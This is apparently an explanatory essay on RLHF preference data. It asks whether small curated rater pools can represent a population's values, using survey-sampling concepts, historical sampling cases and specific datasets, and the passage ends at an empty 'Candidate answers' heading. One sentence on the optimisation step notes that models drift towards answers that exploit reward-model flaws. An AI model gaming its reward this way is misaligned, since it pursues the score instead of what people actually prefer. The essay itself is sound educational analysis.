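# Can a small curated preference dataset stand in for a population's values?

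## Preference data, reward models and the terms of survey sampling

Large language models get most of their knowledge from being trained to predict the next word in text. A model with only this training can write fluently but still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Developers therefore add a later stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read several answers to the same prompt (the request a user types) and choose the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model towards answers of that kind. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no computer can check in the same way whether a story is engaging. Developers still depend on human choices for such tasks.

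Relatively few people make the choices recorded in preference data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the method for chat assistants. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset drew on a little over 6,400 people. Far more people use such models. Whether the choices of a few thousand people can represent everyone else's values is a sampling question, and survey researchers have a well-developed vocabulary for it.

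A comparison is one person's recorded choice between two or more answers to the same prompt. A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons for training or testing a model. A rater is a person who makes comparisons; many papers say annotator or labeler. A curated set is a small preference dataset whose makers deliberately selected its people, prompts or comparisons instead of taking them as they came.

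### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT procedure in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several model-written answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with high scores.

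The second step uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that most people can say which of two answers has more of a quality such as tone or politeness, even though nobody can write down the single correct answer for it.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new one attached that outputs a single number. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

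P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

loss = − average of log P(the chosen answer over the rejected one)

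over all comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A. If d is the score gap, the average loss is −0.7 log P(d) − 0.3 log(1 − P(d)). It is smallest where P(d) equals 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, because only the gap affects the loss. In the statistical terms Liu and colleagues use, pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

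The same 0.85 can arise if 70 of 100 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, or if all 100 are nearly indifferent and each would pick A seven times out of ten. The formula has no term for the rater, so the fitted model is the same in both cases. Even the 70–30 split is hard to estimate from real datasets, because few of them put the same prompt to 100 people. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, from a team of about 40, and a reward model fitted to such data can estimate the split only by pooling similar prompts.

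Some datasets record more than which answer the rater preferred. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters also marked whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, and the researchers tried loss functions that use this strength, for instance by multiplying the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3. Reward models can also be trained without comparisons. In the original *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer separately on five-point scales, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these scores by least squares.

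Ranking several answers produces many comparisons with little effort. InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into one dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Evidently, 36 judgments by one person on one prompt provide much less information than 36 judgments by different people on different prompts.

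### From the score to the model's behaviour

In the third step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this tends to go wrong: the language model drifts towards odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

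where the reference model is the language model as it stood before this step, the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The exact solution to this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model produces the two earlier answers, whose scores differ by 0.85, equally often. With τ = 1, the new model gives A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, which happens to match the split among the raters. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so the answer that 30% of raters preferred almost never appears. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows that even a dataset that represents preferences accurately can produce a model that does not. If the dataset gets the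 70% wrong, that error also affects the model.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It expresses the score gap between two answers in terms of how much more probable each has become relative to the reference model, then adjusts the language model itself to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. It uses the same comparisons as reward modelling, so the same questions about who made them apply.

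Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. They named the contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and themselves, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They also named OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

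### The survey chain

A survey estimates something about a large group from the answers of a small one. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on software for correcting unrepresentative samples, sets out the steps at which the small group can come to differ from the large one.

The target population is the group the researcher wants to learn about, which for a preference dataset is the people whose values it is meant to represent. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which the researcher can draw. Coverage error arises when part of the target population has no chance of entering the frame, as when an online survey misses people without internet access. The researcher draws a sample from the frame, and a unit's inclusion probability is its chance of being in that sample. Sampling error arises because the researcher happened to draw these people and not others. Some of those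 invited decline, and the rest are the respondents. Nonresponse error arises if the respondents differ from those who could have taken part but did not.

Sampling error is the only one of these errors that reliably shrinks as the sample grows. The standard example is the 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which sent ballots to 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a clear victory for Alfred Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. The sampling frame of magazine readers, telephone subscribers and club members left out many poorer voters, though Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return their ballots.

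The last link is the weighted estimate. The researcher gives each respondent i a weight wᵢ, larger for kinds of people who are scarce among the respondents, and computes

weighted mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is the respondent's answer. Return to the 100 raters, and suppose 80 are under 40 and 20 are older. Of the younger raters 80% choose A, and of the older ones 30%, which makes 70 choices in all. If the target population is half under 40 and half over, each younger rater should have a weight of 0.625 and each older one 2.5. The weighted share for A is then 55%, and the score gap that fits it is 0.20 instead of 0.85. The two people in the next room who never joined the panel have changed nothing here; the whole correction depends on age being the trait that matters.

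Everything so far concerns who answers, which survey researchers call representation. They also consider measurement, which concerns whether a recorded answer captures what the researcher meant to learn. A badly worded question gives a wrong result even with a perfect sample. Errors of representation and measurement make up total survey error.

### Where preference data fits, and where it does not

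Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, applied these terms to data that people label for machine learning. They argue that in both surveys and labelling, each recorded answer should capture the judgment of the person who gave it, and the people should represent the relevant population. Bias enters when the same traits affect both who takes up the work and what they answer. In their example, a cyclist annoyed by cars in the bike lane is more willing than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation in them.

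Most survey-sampling terms have clear counterparts in InstructGPT, but the target population is unclear. It could be OpenAI's customers, their end users or everyone the model affects, and Eckman and colleagues leave the same question open for labelling in general. The sampling frame for people was the workers OpenAI could reach through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI used a screening test to select among them, partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. The reward model corresponds to the weighted estimate, and its loss has no term for the rater's background, so a contractor's weight is the amount of work he or she did.

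On the measurement side, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, pair the effect of an interviewer on an answer with the effect of an annotator on a label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give this side a formula. The label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

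label = true value of item j + difficulty of item j + tendency of rater i + situational noise

Difficulty covers ambiguous items that mislead even careful people, tendency covers stable traits such as expertise or ideological leaning, and the last term covers fatigue and distraction. This version assumes that each item has one true value for everybody, but Chew and colleagues extend it to tasks where the true value differs from rater to rater. Preference data contain both kinds of task. If two raters disagree about which summary is accurate, checking the text can settle it. A contested item is a prompt and set of answers on which people disagree because their values differ, and averaging the raters on such an item removes the disagreement that the dataset was meant to record.

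Preference datasets differ from surveys in one way that helps the case for small datasets. A pollster wants the population's answer to each question, while a developer wants a model that predicts preferences on new prompts. According to Eckman and colleagues, this means the dataset as a whole needs to reflect the population's views, and it matters less whether any single item does.

The most important difference is that a survey researcher writes the questions and answer options and samples only people, while building a preference dataset means sampling people, prompts and candidate answers, each from its own frame. The 2026 course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter covers the choice of items as well as the usual choice of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also considers the choice of answers, which normally come from language models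 with their own leanings.

If the draws of people, prompts and answer sets are independent, their three inclusion probabilities multiply. Suppose that 10% of a population holds some view, 5% of prompts touch on it, and 20% of the answer sets for those prompts contain an answer expressing it. Then one comparison in a thousand can register the view, or about ten in a dataset of 10,000. Recruiting a perfect cross-section of people would not change that figure. If no answer ever expresses the view, the figure is zero however many people take part.

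Preference datasets differ in how they sample people, prompts and answers. About 80% of the prompts in the InstructGPT reward data came from customers and the rest from contractors. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and Nvidia's own models generated 86% of the answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote their own prompts and scored answers from 21 models, so the choice of participants largely determined the prompts. Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) combines set prompts with ones the raters wrote.

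The dataset sizes below are not all in the same unit. A PRISM interaction is one message with the scored answers to it, while a HelpSteer pair has a single verdict combined from several raters' judgments.

| Dataset | Raters | Size | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | 33,207 training prompts, 4–9 ranked answers each | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test |
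| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | about 1,000, all in the US | 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each; 7,118 pairs in the later preference release | Scale AI |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 27,172 interactions; 68,371 scored answers | Prolific, a research panel; samples matched to the census in the UK and US, balanced by region elsewhere |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | over 6,400, from 77 countries or regions | 40,476 pairs | Scale AI and Translated, with specialists for science, code and languages |
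| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603, in five countries | 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers | a data-labelling platform, paid by the hour |

Dividing each dataset's size by its number of raters gives about 18 interactions per person in PRISM, 65 comparisons in Community Alignment and, if the contractors shared the work evenly, 830 ranked prompts in InstructGPT. In all five datasets, the sampling frame for raters is a panel or paid workforce that its members chose to join, and none of the rater groups is a random sample of a population.

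## What "representative" means, and the argument that a small set can be enough

A group of raters that is not a random sample may still be representative in another sense. In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of "representative" from everyday writing, science and statistics. Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, count nine meanings in those papers. One, which Kruskal and Mosteller called general acclaim, only praises the data. Four others make checkable claims about a dataset.

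### Four meanings of the word

A miniature is a sample that matches the population on chosen traits. If half the population is over 40, so is half the sample. Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed such samples to an international meeting in 1895, and he expected them to be accurate on traits he had not matched, too. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) explains why no sample can be a miniature in every respect. It would have to match every combination of traits, and ten yes-or-no traits already make 1,024 combinations, too many for a sample of 1,000 people to cover. Anyone who calls a sample a miniature therefore has to say which traits it matches.

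In a probability sample, every member of the target population had a known, nonzero chance of being selected, though the chances need not be equal. The researcher can weight each person selected by the inverse of that chance, so someone who had a 1 in 100 chance counts for 100 people (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023). The term describes how the sample was drawn, and a particular sample can still differ greatly from the population by chance.

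A sample can also be representative in the sense that it contains every kind of case, in whatever proportions. Kruskal and Mosteller called this coverage. The term describes the sample, unlike coverage error, which concerns the sampling frame.

Finally, a sample may consist of typical cases. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) traces this practice to the "average man" of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet. Surveys based on his idea studied ordinary people and avoided extreme ones. The sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study *Middletown* partly because they wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. Yet, as Chasalow and Levy recount, they admitted that its largely white, native-born population was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents' answers out of their results.

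To see how the four differ, suppose 10,000 people have views on how a chatbot should answer someone whose parent has just died, and a developer wants 20 raters.

| Preferred answer | Population | Miniature | Every kind of view | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 6,000 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| Sympathy alone | 3,000 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Referral to a counsellor | 900 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A prayer | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

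The miniature is as close to the population as 20 people can be, but it contains nobody who wants a prayer. The set with every kind of view includes people who want a prayer, but only 25% of its members want practical advice, compared with 60% of the population. A simple random sample of 20 gives everyone the same 1 in 500 chance of being chosen, but it has an 82% chance of including nobody who wants a prayer. There is also about a 24% chance that half or fewer of its members will want practical advice.

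One set can also meet two of the definitions. If the developer drew five people at random from each group and knew the size of the groups, weights of 1,200, 600, 180 and 20 would restore the true proportions. In practice, developers do not know people's views before asking, so they can match or stratify only on traits they can see, such as age and country, and hope that views correlate with those traits.

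### The Italian census districts

Statisticians tested that hope on a national scale in the 1920s. They were still divided between random selection and purposive selection, in which the researcher picks units so that the sample matches known facts about the population. A 1926 report to the International Statistical Institute recommended both. Corrado Gini, now best known for his index of inequality, served on the committee behind the report.

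Soon afterwards Gini and his colleague Galvani had to apply the advice. Italy's statistical office planned to destroy all but about 15% of the original household sheets from the 1921 census, keeping the rest for future research. The sample had to work for questions nobody could yet specify, just as a preference dataset must work for prompts no rater has seen.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, describes how Gini and Galvani chose their sample. Italy had 8,354 communes, grouped into 214 districts. Gini and Galvani thought it too difficult to match averages by hand with thousands of communes, so they worked with districts. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national average income. They therefore chose 29 deliberately, looking for a combination whose averages on seven characteristics,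 called controls, nearly equalled the national averages. The birth rate was one of these controls. The district figures survive in SDAResources' *gini data*, a dataset that also covers characteristics such as income, farm work, altitude and population density.

Because the office had already tabulated the full census, Gini and Galvani could check their sample against it. The averages of the seven controls matched well, but the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. Distributions, meaning how many people or places fell at each level, matched worse still, even for the controls. Gini and Galvani ended by doubting whether "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

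A sample can match the population's average on a control without matching its distribution. Districts with 20, 30 and 40 births per 1,000 people average 30, and so does a sample made up entirely of districts with 30. Langel and Tillé cite the statistician Frank Yates, who noticed that purposive selection favours units near the average and so produces samples with too little variation.

Neyman, a Polish statistician, explained the failure on other characteristics. Estimates from a purposive sample are reliable only if the characteristic of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the control. He plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the line was far from straight. He then made up a country of nine small districts, three each with a control value of −1, 0 and +1. One possible sample of four districts matches the national average of the control exactly.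 When the characteristic averages −9, 0 and +9 in the three groups, the relationship is a straight line and this sample gives exactly the right national figure. If the middle group's average rises from 0 to 9, the true national figure becomes 3 but the sample gives 5.1. Although the sample matches the control's average, five of its seven people come from the middle districts, where only a third of the country's people live.

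His other main objection was that the sample had too few units. The 29 districts held very many people, but Gini and Galvani had made only 29 choices. Neyman compared them to a gambler who stakes £100 on one even bet. Someone who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of ending within £15 or £20 of where he began. Brewer, in *The Second Controversy*, considers this objection unanswerable and notes that a 15% sample of communes would have had 1,200 or 1,300 units.

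Neyman redefined "representative" as a property of the sampling method. A method is representative if it lets the researcher attach a margin of error to any sample it produces, with a stated frequency of mistakes, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Random sampling within strata meets this definition, but purposive selection does not, because its accuracy depends on assumptions that only a much larger inquiry could check. Neyman wrote that purposive selection may give excellent results, but that these would be due to intuition and luck. He recommended stratified random sampling, with units as small as possible, as the only method fit for general use. His own survey of Polish workers drew 1,621 of 123,383 small areas, and he could estimate its likely error before any census figures were available for comparison.

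Neyman allowed an exception. When the aim is to learn how one quantity depends on another, a researcher may do better to deliberately pick cases spread widely over the range. He thought such situations were rare, but training a reward model is arguably one of them, since the developer wants to learn how preference depends on the features of an answer.

Random sampling became standard over the next decade or so, but purposive matching later returned in improved forms, including methods that draw at random among samples that match known population totals. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, official surveys of businesses use these methods, especially in France. Matching helps to the extent that the matched traits predict the answer, and the random draw protects against bias from other traits. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*,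 defends balanced samples however the researcher obtained them, because social scientists can rarely draw a true random sample and checking the balance of an imperfect one shows where to improve it. Preference datasets also lack true random samples, since their raters are volunteers.

The Italian result does not show that every curated set fails, because its sample consisted of a few very large units, a weakness that a dataset with thousands of raters avoids. But the sample matched the population well on seven controls and still had errors elsewhere. Gini and Galvani found those errors only because they had the whole census. No census of preferences exists, so similar errors in a curated preference dataset could go undetected.

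### What is to be estimated

Whether a set is large enough depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose 70% of a population prefers answer A to answer B on a single item, and the raters are a simple random sample who report their preferences correctly. A developer needs about 320 raters to estimate the 70% to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, but only 15 to identify the majority answer with the same reliability.

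If the true split is closer, at 51 to 49, estimating each side's share still takes only about 380 raters, but identifying the majority takes nearly 6,800. A developer who wants majority verdicts therefore needs very few raters on lopsided items but a great many on close ones.

Averages and majorities can also favour different options. Suppose 60 people find A slightly better, which counts as 1 point each, and 40 find B much better, which counts as 3 points each. A wins the majority by 60 to 40, but B wins on average strength of preference because it gets 120 points to A's 60. A larger sample doesn't resolve this, because the majority and the average are different quantities.

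Representing the whole distribution of views takes more raters when some views are rare. A random sample needs 299 raters to have a 95% chance of including even one person from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and about 1,500 to estimate the group's share to within half a percentage point. More generally, *Nonparametric Definition of the Representativeness of a Sample* (1958) gives tables of how large a random sample must be to reflect an unknown distribution to a chosen degree, without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

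Most developers want something else again, a scoring function that works on prompts nobody has judged. They can then do with a single rater per item, but they need variety among the items. Imagine that preferences depend only on an answer's length and politeness:

score = a × length + b × politeness

If the two answers in every pair differ only in length, no number of comparisons will reveal b. But if the pairs vary in both respects, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to estimate a and b well enough to score any answer.

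This is where Neyman's exception helps the curated set. In the simplest case, a straight-line relation with the same amount of noise everywhere, the variance of an estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and xᵢ is the value of the feature in case i. Doubling the spread of the cases multiplies the denominator by four, so 100 widely spread cases give as much precision as 400 with half the spread. A well-chosen small set can in this way beat a larger random one. The advantage depends on the relation really being a straight line and on the developer having thought of the right features. If preference rises with politeness up to a point and then falls, pairs taken only from the two extremes will not reveal it.

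### Whose preferences count

The estimate also depends on the target population. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 raters were under 40, and 80% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones chose A. The raw share of 70% is right for the model's users if 80% of them are also under 40, and the weighted share of 55% is right for a country's residents if half are. If the target is everyone the model affects, and only 30% of them are under 40, the share falls to 45% and a majority prefers the other option. The 20 older raters then carry 70% of the weight, so a panel that was large enough to describe users is small for describing everyone affected.

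The problem grows quickly with the number of groups. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes it as the sparse-cell problem, in which even a large survey has few respondents with each combination of traits. If PRISM's 1,500 participants were spread evenly across their 75 countries of birth, there would be 20 per country. Dividing each country evenly by sex and three age bands would leave about three per group.

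Choosing a population requires some view of why raters' choices should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three answers. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A developer should then choose people who reproduce that judgment, and a small, well-trained team may be enough, though the result represents only the designers. Raters may instead provide evidence. If the evidence is about facts, expertise matters more than a cross-section of the public. If it is about a community's standards, the raters must reflect the community, and Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side because the aim is to learn how opinion divides.

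On Coyne's remaining view, raters have authority to decide how the system behaves, somewhat as a small legislature does. They have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public. A curated set could therefore predict the public's choices perfectly and still be inadequate, because the people in it would have no standing to decide for others. The rest of the argument is about using raters as evidence, and whether a small set gives the right information about a population's values.

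### The argument for substitution

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) advise developers to define the target population before recruiting raters. The claim is that, once a developer has done this, a reward model trained on the small set would score answers much as it would if the whole population had judged all the relevant prompts, and that these scores fairly represent the population's values. This claim rests on six premises.

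1. The set covers the people and topics that matter.
2. Selection is unrelated to values. People in the set choose as people outside it with the same recorded traits would choose, and the selection of prompts and answers does not favour one side.
3. The comparisons carry enough independent information to keep chance error small.
4. The raters' choices express their values.
5. The reward model generalises to new prompts.
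6. A single score for each answer is a fair summary of the population's preferences.

Meeting one premise does not make up for failing another. Collecting more comparisons, for instance, reduces chance error but does not add the preferences of a group that the recruiters never reached.

Coverage is plausible because there are far fewer kinds of view than people. A few hundred carefully chosen raters could include every major position on most subjects, and a developer can use existing opinion surveys to find which subjects divide people. A view held by a sizeable part of the population would count against the premise if no rater shared it, no prompt raised it or no candidate answer expressed it.

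A developer can defend the assumption that selection is unrelated to values by noting that recruiters usually choose people for their language skills, availability and willingness to accept the pay, none of which obviously depends on values. Matching on age, sex and country removes some of the remaining differences. A direct test would give the same comparisons to the curated raters and to a random sample of the target population. If the two groups still disagreed after weighting for all the recorded traits, the assumption would be false. Gini and Galvani's districts failed this kind of test.

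The third premise relies on the fact that a sample's precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not the size of the population. A random sample of 1,000 is about as precise for 300 million people as for 300,000. This assumes that the observations are independent. If judgments by the same rater, or on similar prompts, strongly resemble one another, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons may be only as precise as a few hundred independent ones. One sign of this problem would be that scores shift noticeably when the developer removes a handful of raters and retrains the model.

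The argument depends on the premise that a choice between two answers reveals a value. Almost everyone approves of both honesty and kindness in the abstract, but choosing between a blunt answer and a gentle one forces a person to say which matters more in that case. Xu and colleagues regard differences in how raters weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy as real differences in values that developers should preserve. The premise would be in doubt if raters reversed their choices when the answers swapped places on the screen, or if they consistently picked the longer answer and disowned the choice after rereading both.

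Generalisation is more plausible for a reward model than for a formula fitted from scratch, because the underlying language model can already tell a polite answer from a rude one. The comparisons only have to teach it how much people care about politeness, which may not take many examples. Statistical bounds on the remaining error generally assume that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. The premise that the reward model generalises would be false if it predicted choices well on familiar prompts but badly on new topics, or well for most people but badly for one group.

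One reason to use a single score is that the model has to give some answer. Coyne adds an argument from democratic theory, that people can reasonably accept majority decisions when there are many issues and those who lose on one have a chance to win on others. Whether they have that chance depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose a population splits 70 to 30 on each of 100 items. If the splits are unrelated, an average person is on the winning side about 70 times. If the same 30% are always in the minority, they never win and the other 70% always do. A dataset that recorded only the percentages would be identical in both cases, so a developer who wants to know whether the single score is fair has to record which rater made each choice.

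## Coverage: people, prompts and answers that never enter the data

The argument that a small preference dataset can stand in for a population's values assumes that the dataset covers the people and topics that matter. The error from a gap in coverage depends on how many people or topics are missing and how much they differ from those included.

Let u be the share of the target population outside the sampling frame, C the average answer of people inside the frame and U the average answer of people outside it. The true average is

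(1 − u) × C + u × U

Even a perfect survey of the frame gives only C, and the gap between C and the true average is

coverage bias = u × (C − U)

Suppose raters choose between a secular and a religious reply to a question about grief, and the pool they are drawn from excludes 30% of the population. In the pool, 60% of people prefer the secular reply, compared with 30% of those outside it. Support for the secular reply is then 60% in the data but 51% in the whole population, a bias of 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3), or nine percentage points.

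Training can make this error much larger. A reward model fitted to the 60% scores the secular reply 0.41 higher than the religious one, when the correct gap is 0.04. If the developer starts from a model that gives the two replies equally often and optimises with τ = 0.1, the secular reply becomes about 58 times as common as the religious one. With the correct gap, it would be 1.5 times as common.

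More data from the same frame does not help. The standard error falls from about five points with 100 raters to half a point with 10,000, but both estimates centre on 60%. The larger sample's 95% interval runs from 59% to 61% and excludes the true figure, while the smaller sample's interval is just wide enough to include it. Even an unlimited sample from this frame is only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 31 people from the whole population.

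A developer also can't detect the problem from the data, because calculating C − U requires asking people outside the frame. If the developer knows only that 30% of people are missing, the true figure could be anywhere from 42%, if all of them prefer the religious reply, to 72%, if none do. With 5% missing, the range is 57% to 62%. Adjusting the sample to census figures, as *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes, can correct for groups that are scarce in the data, but it helps with absent groups only if the people who stand in for them have the same preferences.

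### People

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but over 40% came from the US and UK, and over 65% were white (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*). PRISM recruited through Prolific, which has few members in much of the world. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to have their own models' answers judged by people in five countries, but they had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

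Panels can also reach different kinds of people in different languages. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, found that Prolific's pool for each language skewed towards a different level of education. The researchers tried to balance their samples, but there were too few Chinese participants to do this at scale. Many Prolific workers also have experience evaluating AI systems, unlike most of the public.

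A paid workforce recruited country by country has similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues wanted the raters for Community Alignment to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, ethnicity and education. But all the instructions were in English, and the labelling company screened for some knowledge of English even in Brazil, France and Italy, so people who spoke none could not take part. About 82% of the Indian raters and 77% of the American ones had completed post-secondary education. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues later selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance them by education, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

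Older contractor pools were far smaller. HH, a widely used Anthropic dataset, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters, and Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of those raters made most of the comparisons.

Researchers have looked for the effects of such gaps in the opinions of finished models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early example by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers to questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The models reflected some groups poorly, including people over 65. The study covered only the US and only English, and its models are now several generations old. It also cannot separate the influence of raters from that of the text on which the models first trained. Multiple-choice polls are also a limited measure, since models often express different values when they answer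 in their own words, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues.

To get around the limits of panels, Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries and 156,658 respondents. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into realistic prompts, each with one reply the person should like and one they should not. The resulting dataset, PLURAL, contains about 500,000 artificial comparisons.

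The generated data retained some of the differences between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated data, against 20% by guessing. Training a model on one country's data also brought it closer to that country's cultural profile in a separate study of managers, reducing the error by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values, though they were judging what was typical of their country rather than what they themselves preferred.

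PLURAL covers people much better than a panel does, but no survey respondent saw the replies. A language model wrote the replies and inferred which one the respondent would choose. The prompts and answers therefore depend on what language models tend to write, so the dataset can miss those that models rarely produce.

### Prompts

For prompts, u is the share of relevant requests that cannot enter the dataset. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied the values in three public datasets: HH, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with model-written answers. They drew up seven categories of value from the philosophical literature, and five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from HH. The five agreed closely in a trial on 200 items. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH and on the other two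 datasets. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84% correct.

| Category | HH, by hand | HH, classifier (chosen answers) | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The WebGPT figure for justice and rights amounts to about eight of 19,578 items. The classifier errs about one time in six, so a count this small is rough, but the dataset clearly contains few such items.

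These categories describe the subject of a conversation more than the values of the raters. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and one about which branch of the armed forces is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge. In HH, the classifier assigned almost exactly the same mix of categories to rejected answers as to chosen ones, which suggests that the prompt largely determines the category. The audit is still useful for describing which topics entered the data.

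Whether the shortage is a coverage error depends on what the dataset is meant to represent. If people rarely ask chatbots about rights, a representative sample of prompts will contain few questions about them. Obi and colleagues accept that an imbalance need not make a model perform badly. They worry more that a handful of items cannot capture the many ways people's views on justice differ, and that objection holds even if the proportions are right.

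Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write the set prompts for Community Alignment and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation, and human and civil rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts. But the set prompts were written so that many people could judge the same item, which makes them the best part of the dataset for measuring disagreement, and they leave out several of the subjects on which people disagree most.

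A gap in the prompts can also distort what a reward model learns about a topic that appears in the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that here breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features. They then estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered that chance by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to what the prompts asked, not because the raters were hostile to it. A reward model trained on these comparisons could still learn to penalise sustainability even on prompts where it matters.

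The same feature can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers, but lower them in HH. An answer that refuses a request loses 31 points on LMArena, whereas HH's raters prefer a model to deflect unethical requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found less conflict. Most personality traits were about equally popular in the three datasets it compared, though politeness helped in PRISM and in a dataset called MultiPref but made almost no difference in the arena data. These datasets differ in their people, prompts and answers, so the comparisons cannot show which of the three is responsible. Still, developers who curate small sets from different sources may get opposite results.

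### Candidate answers

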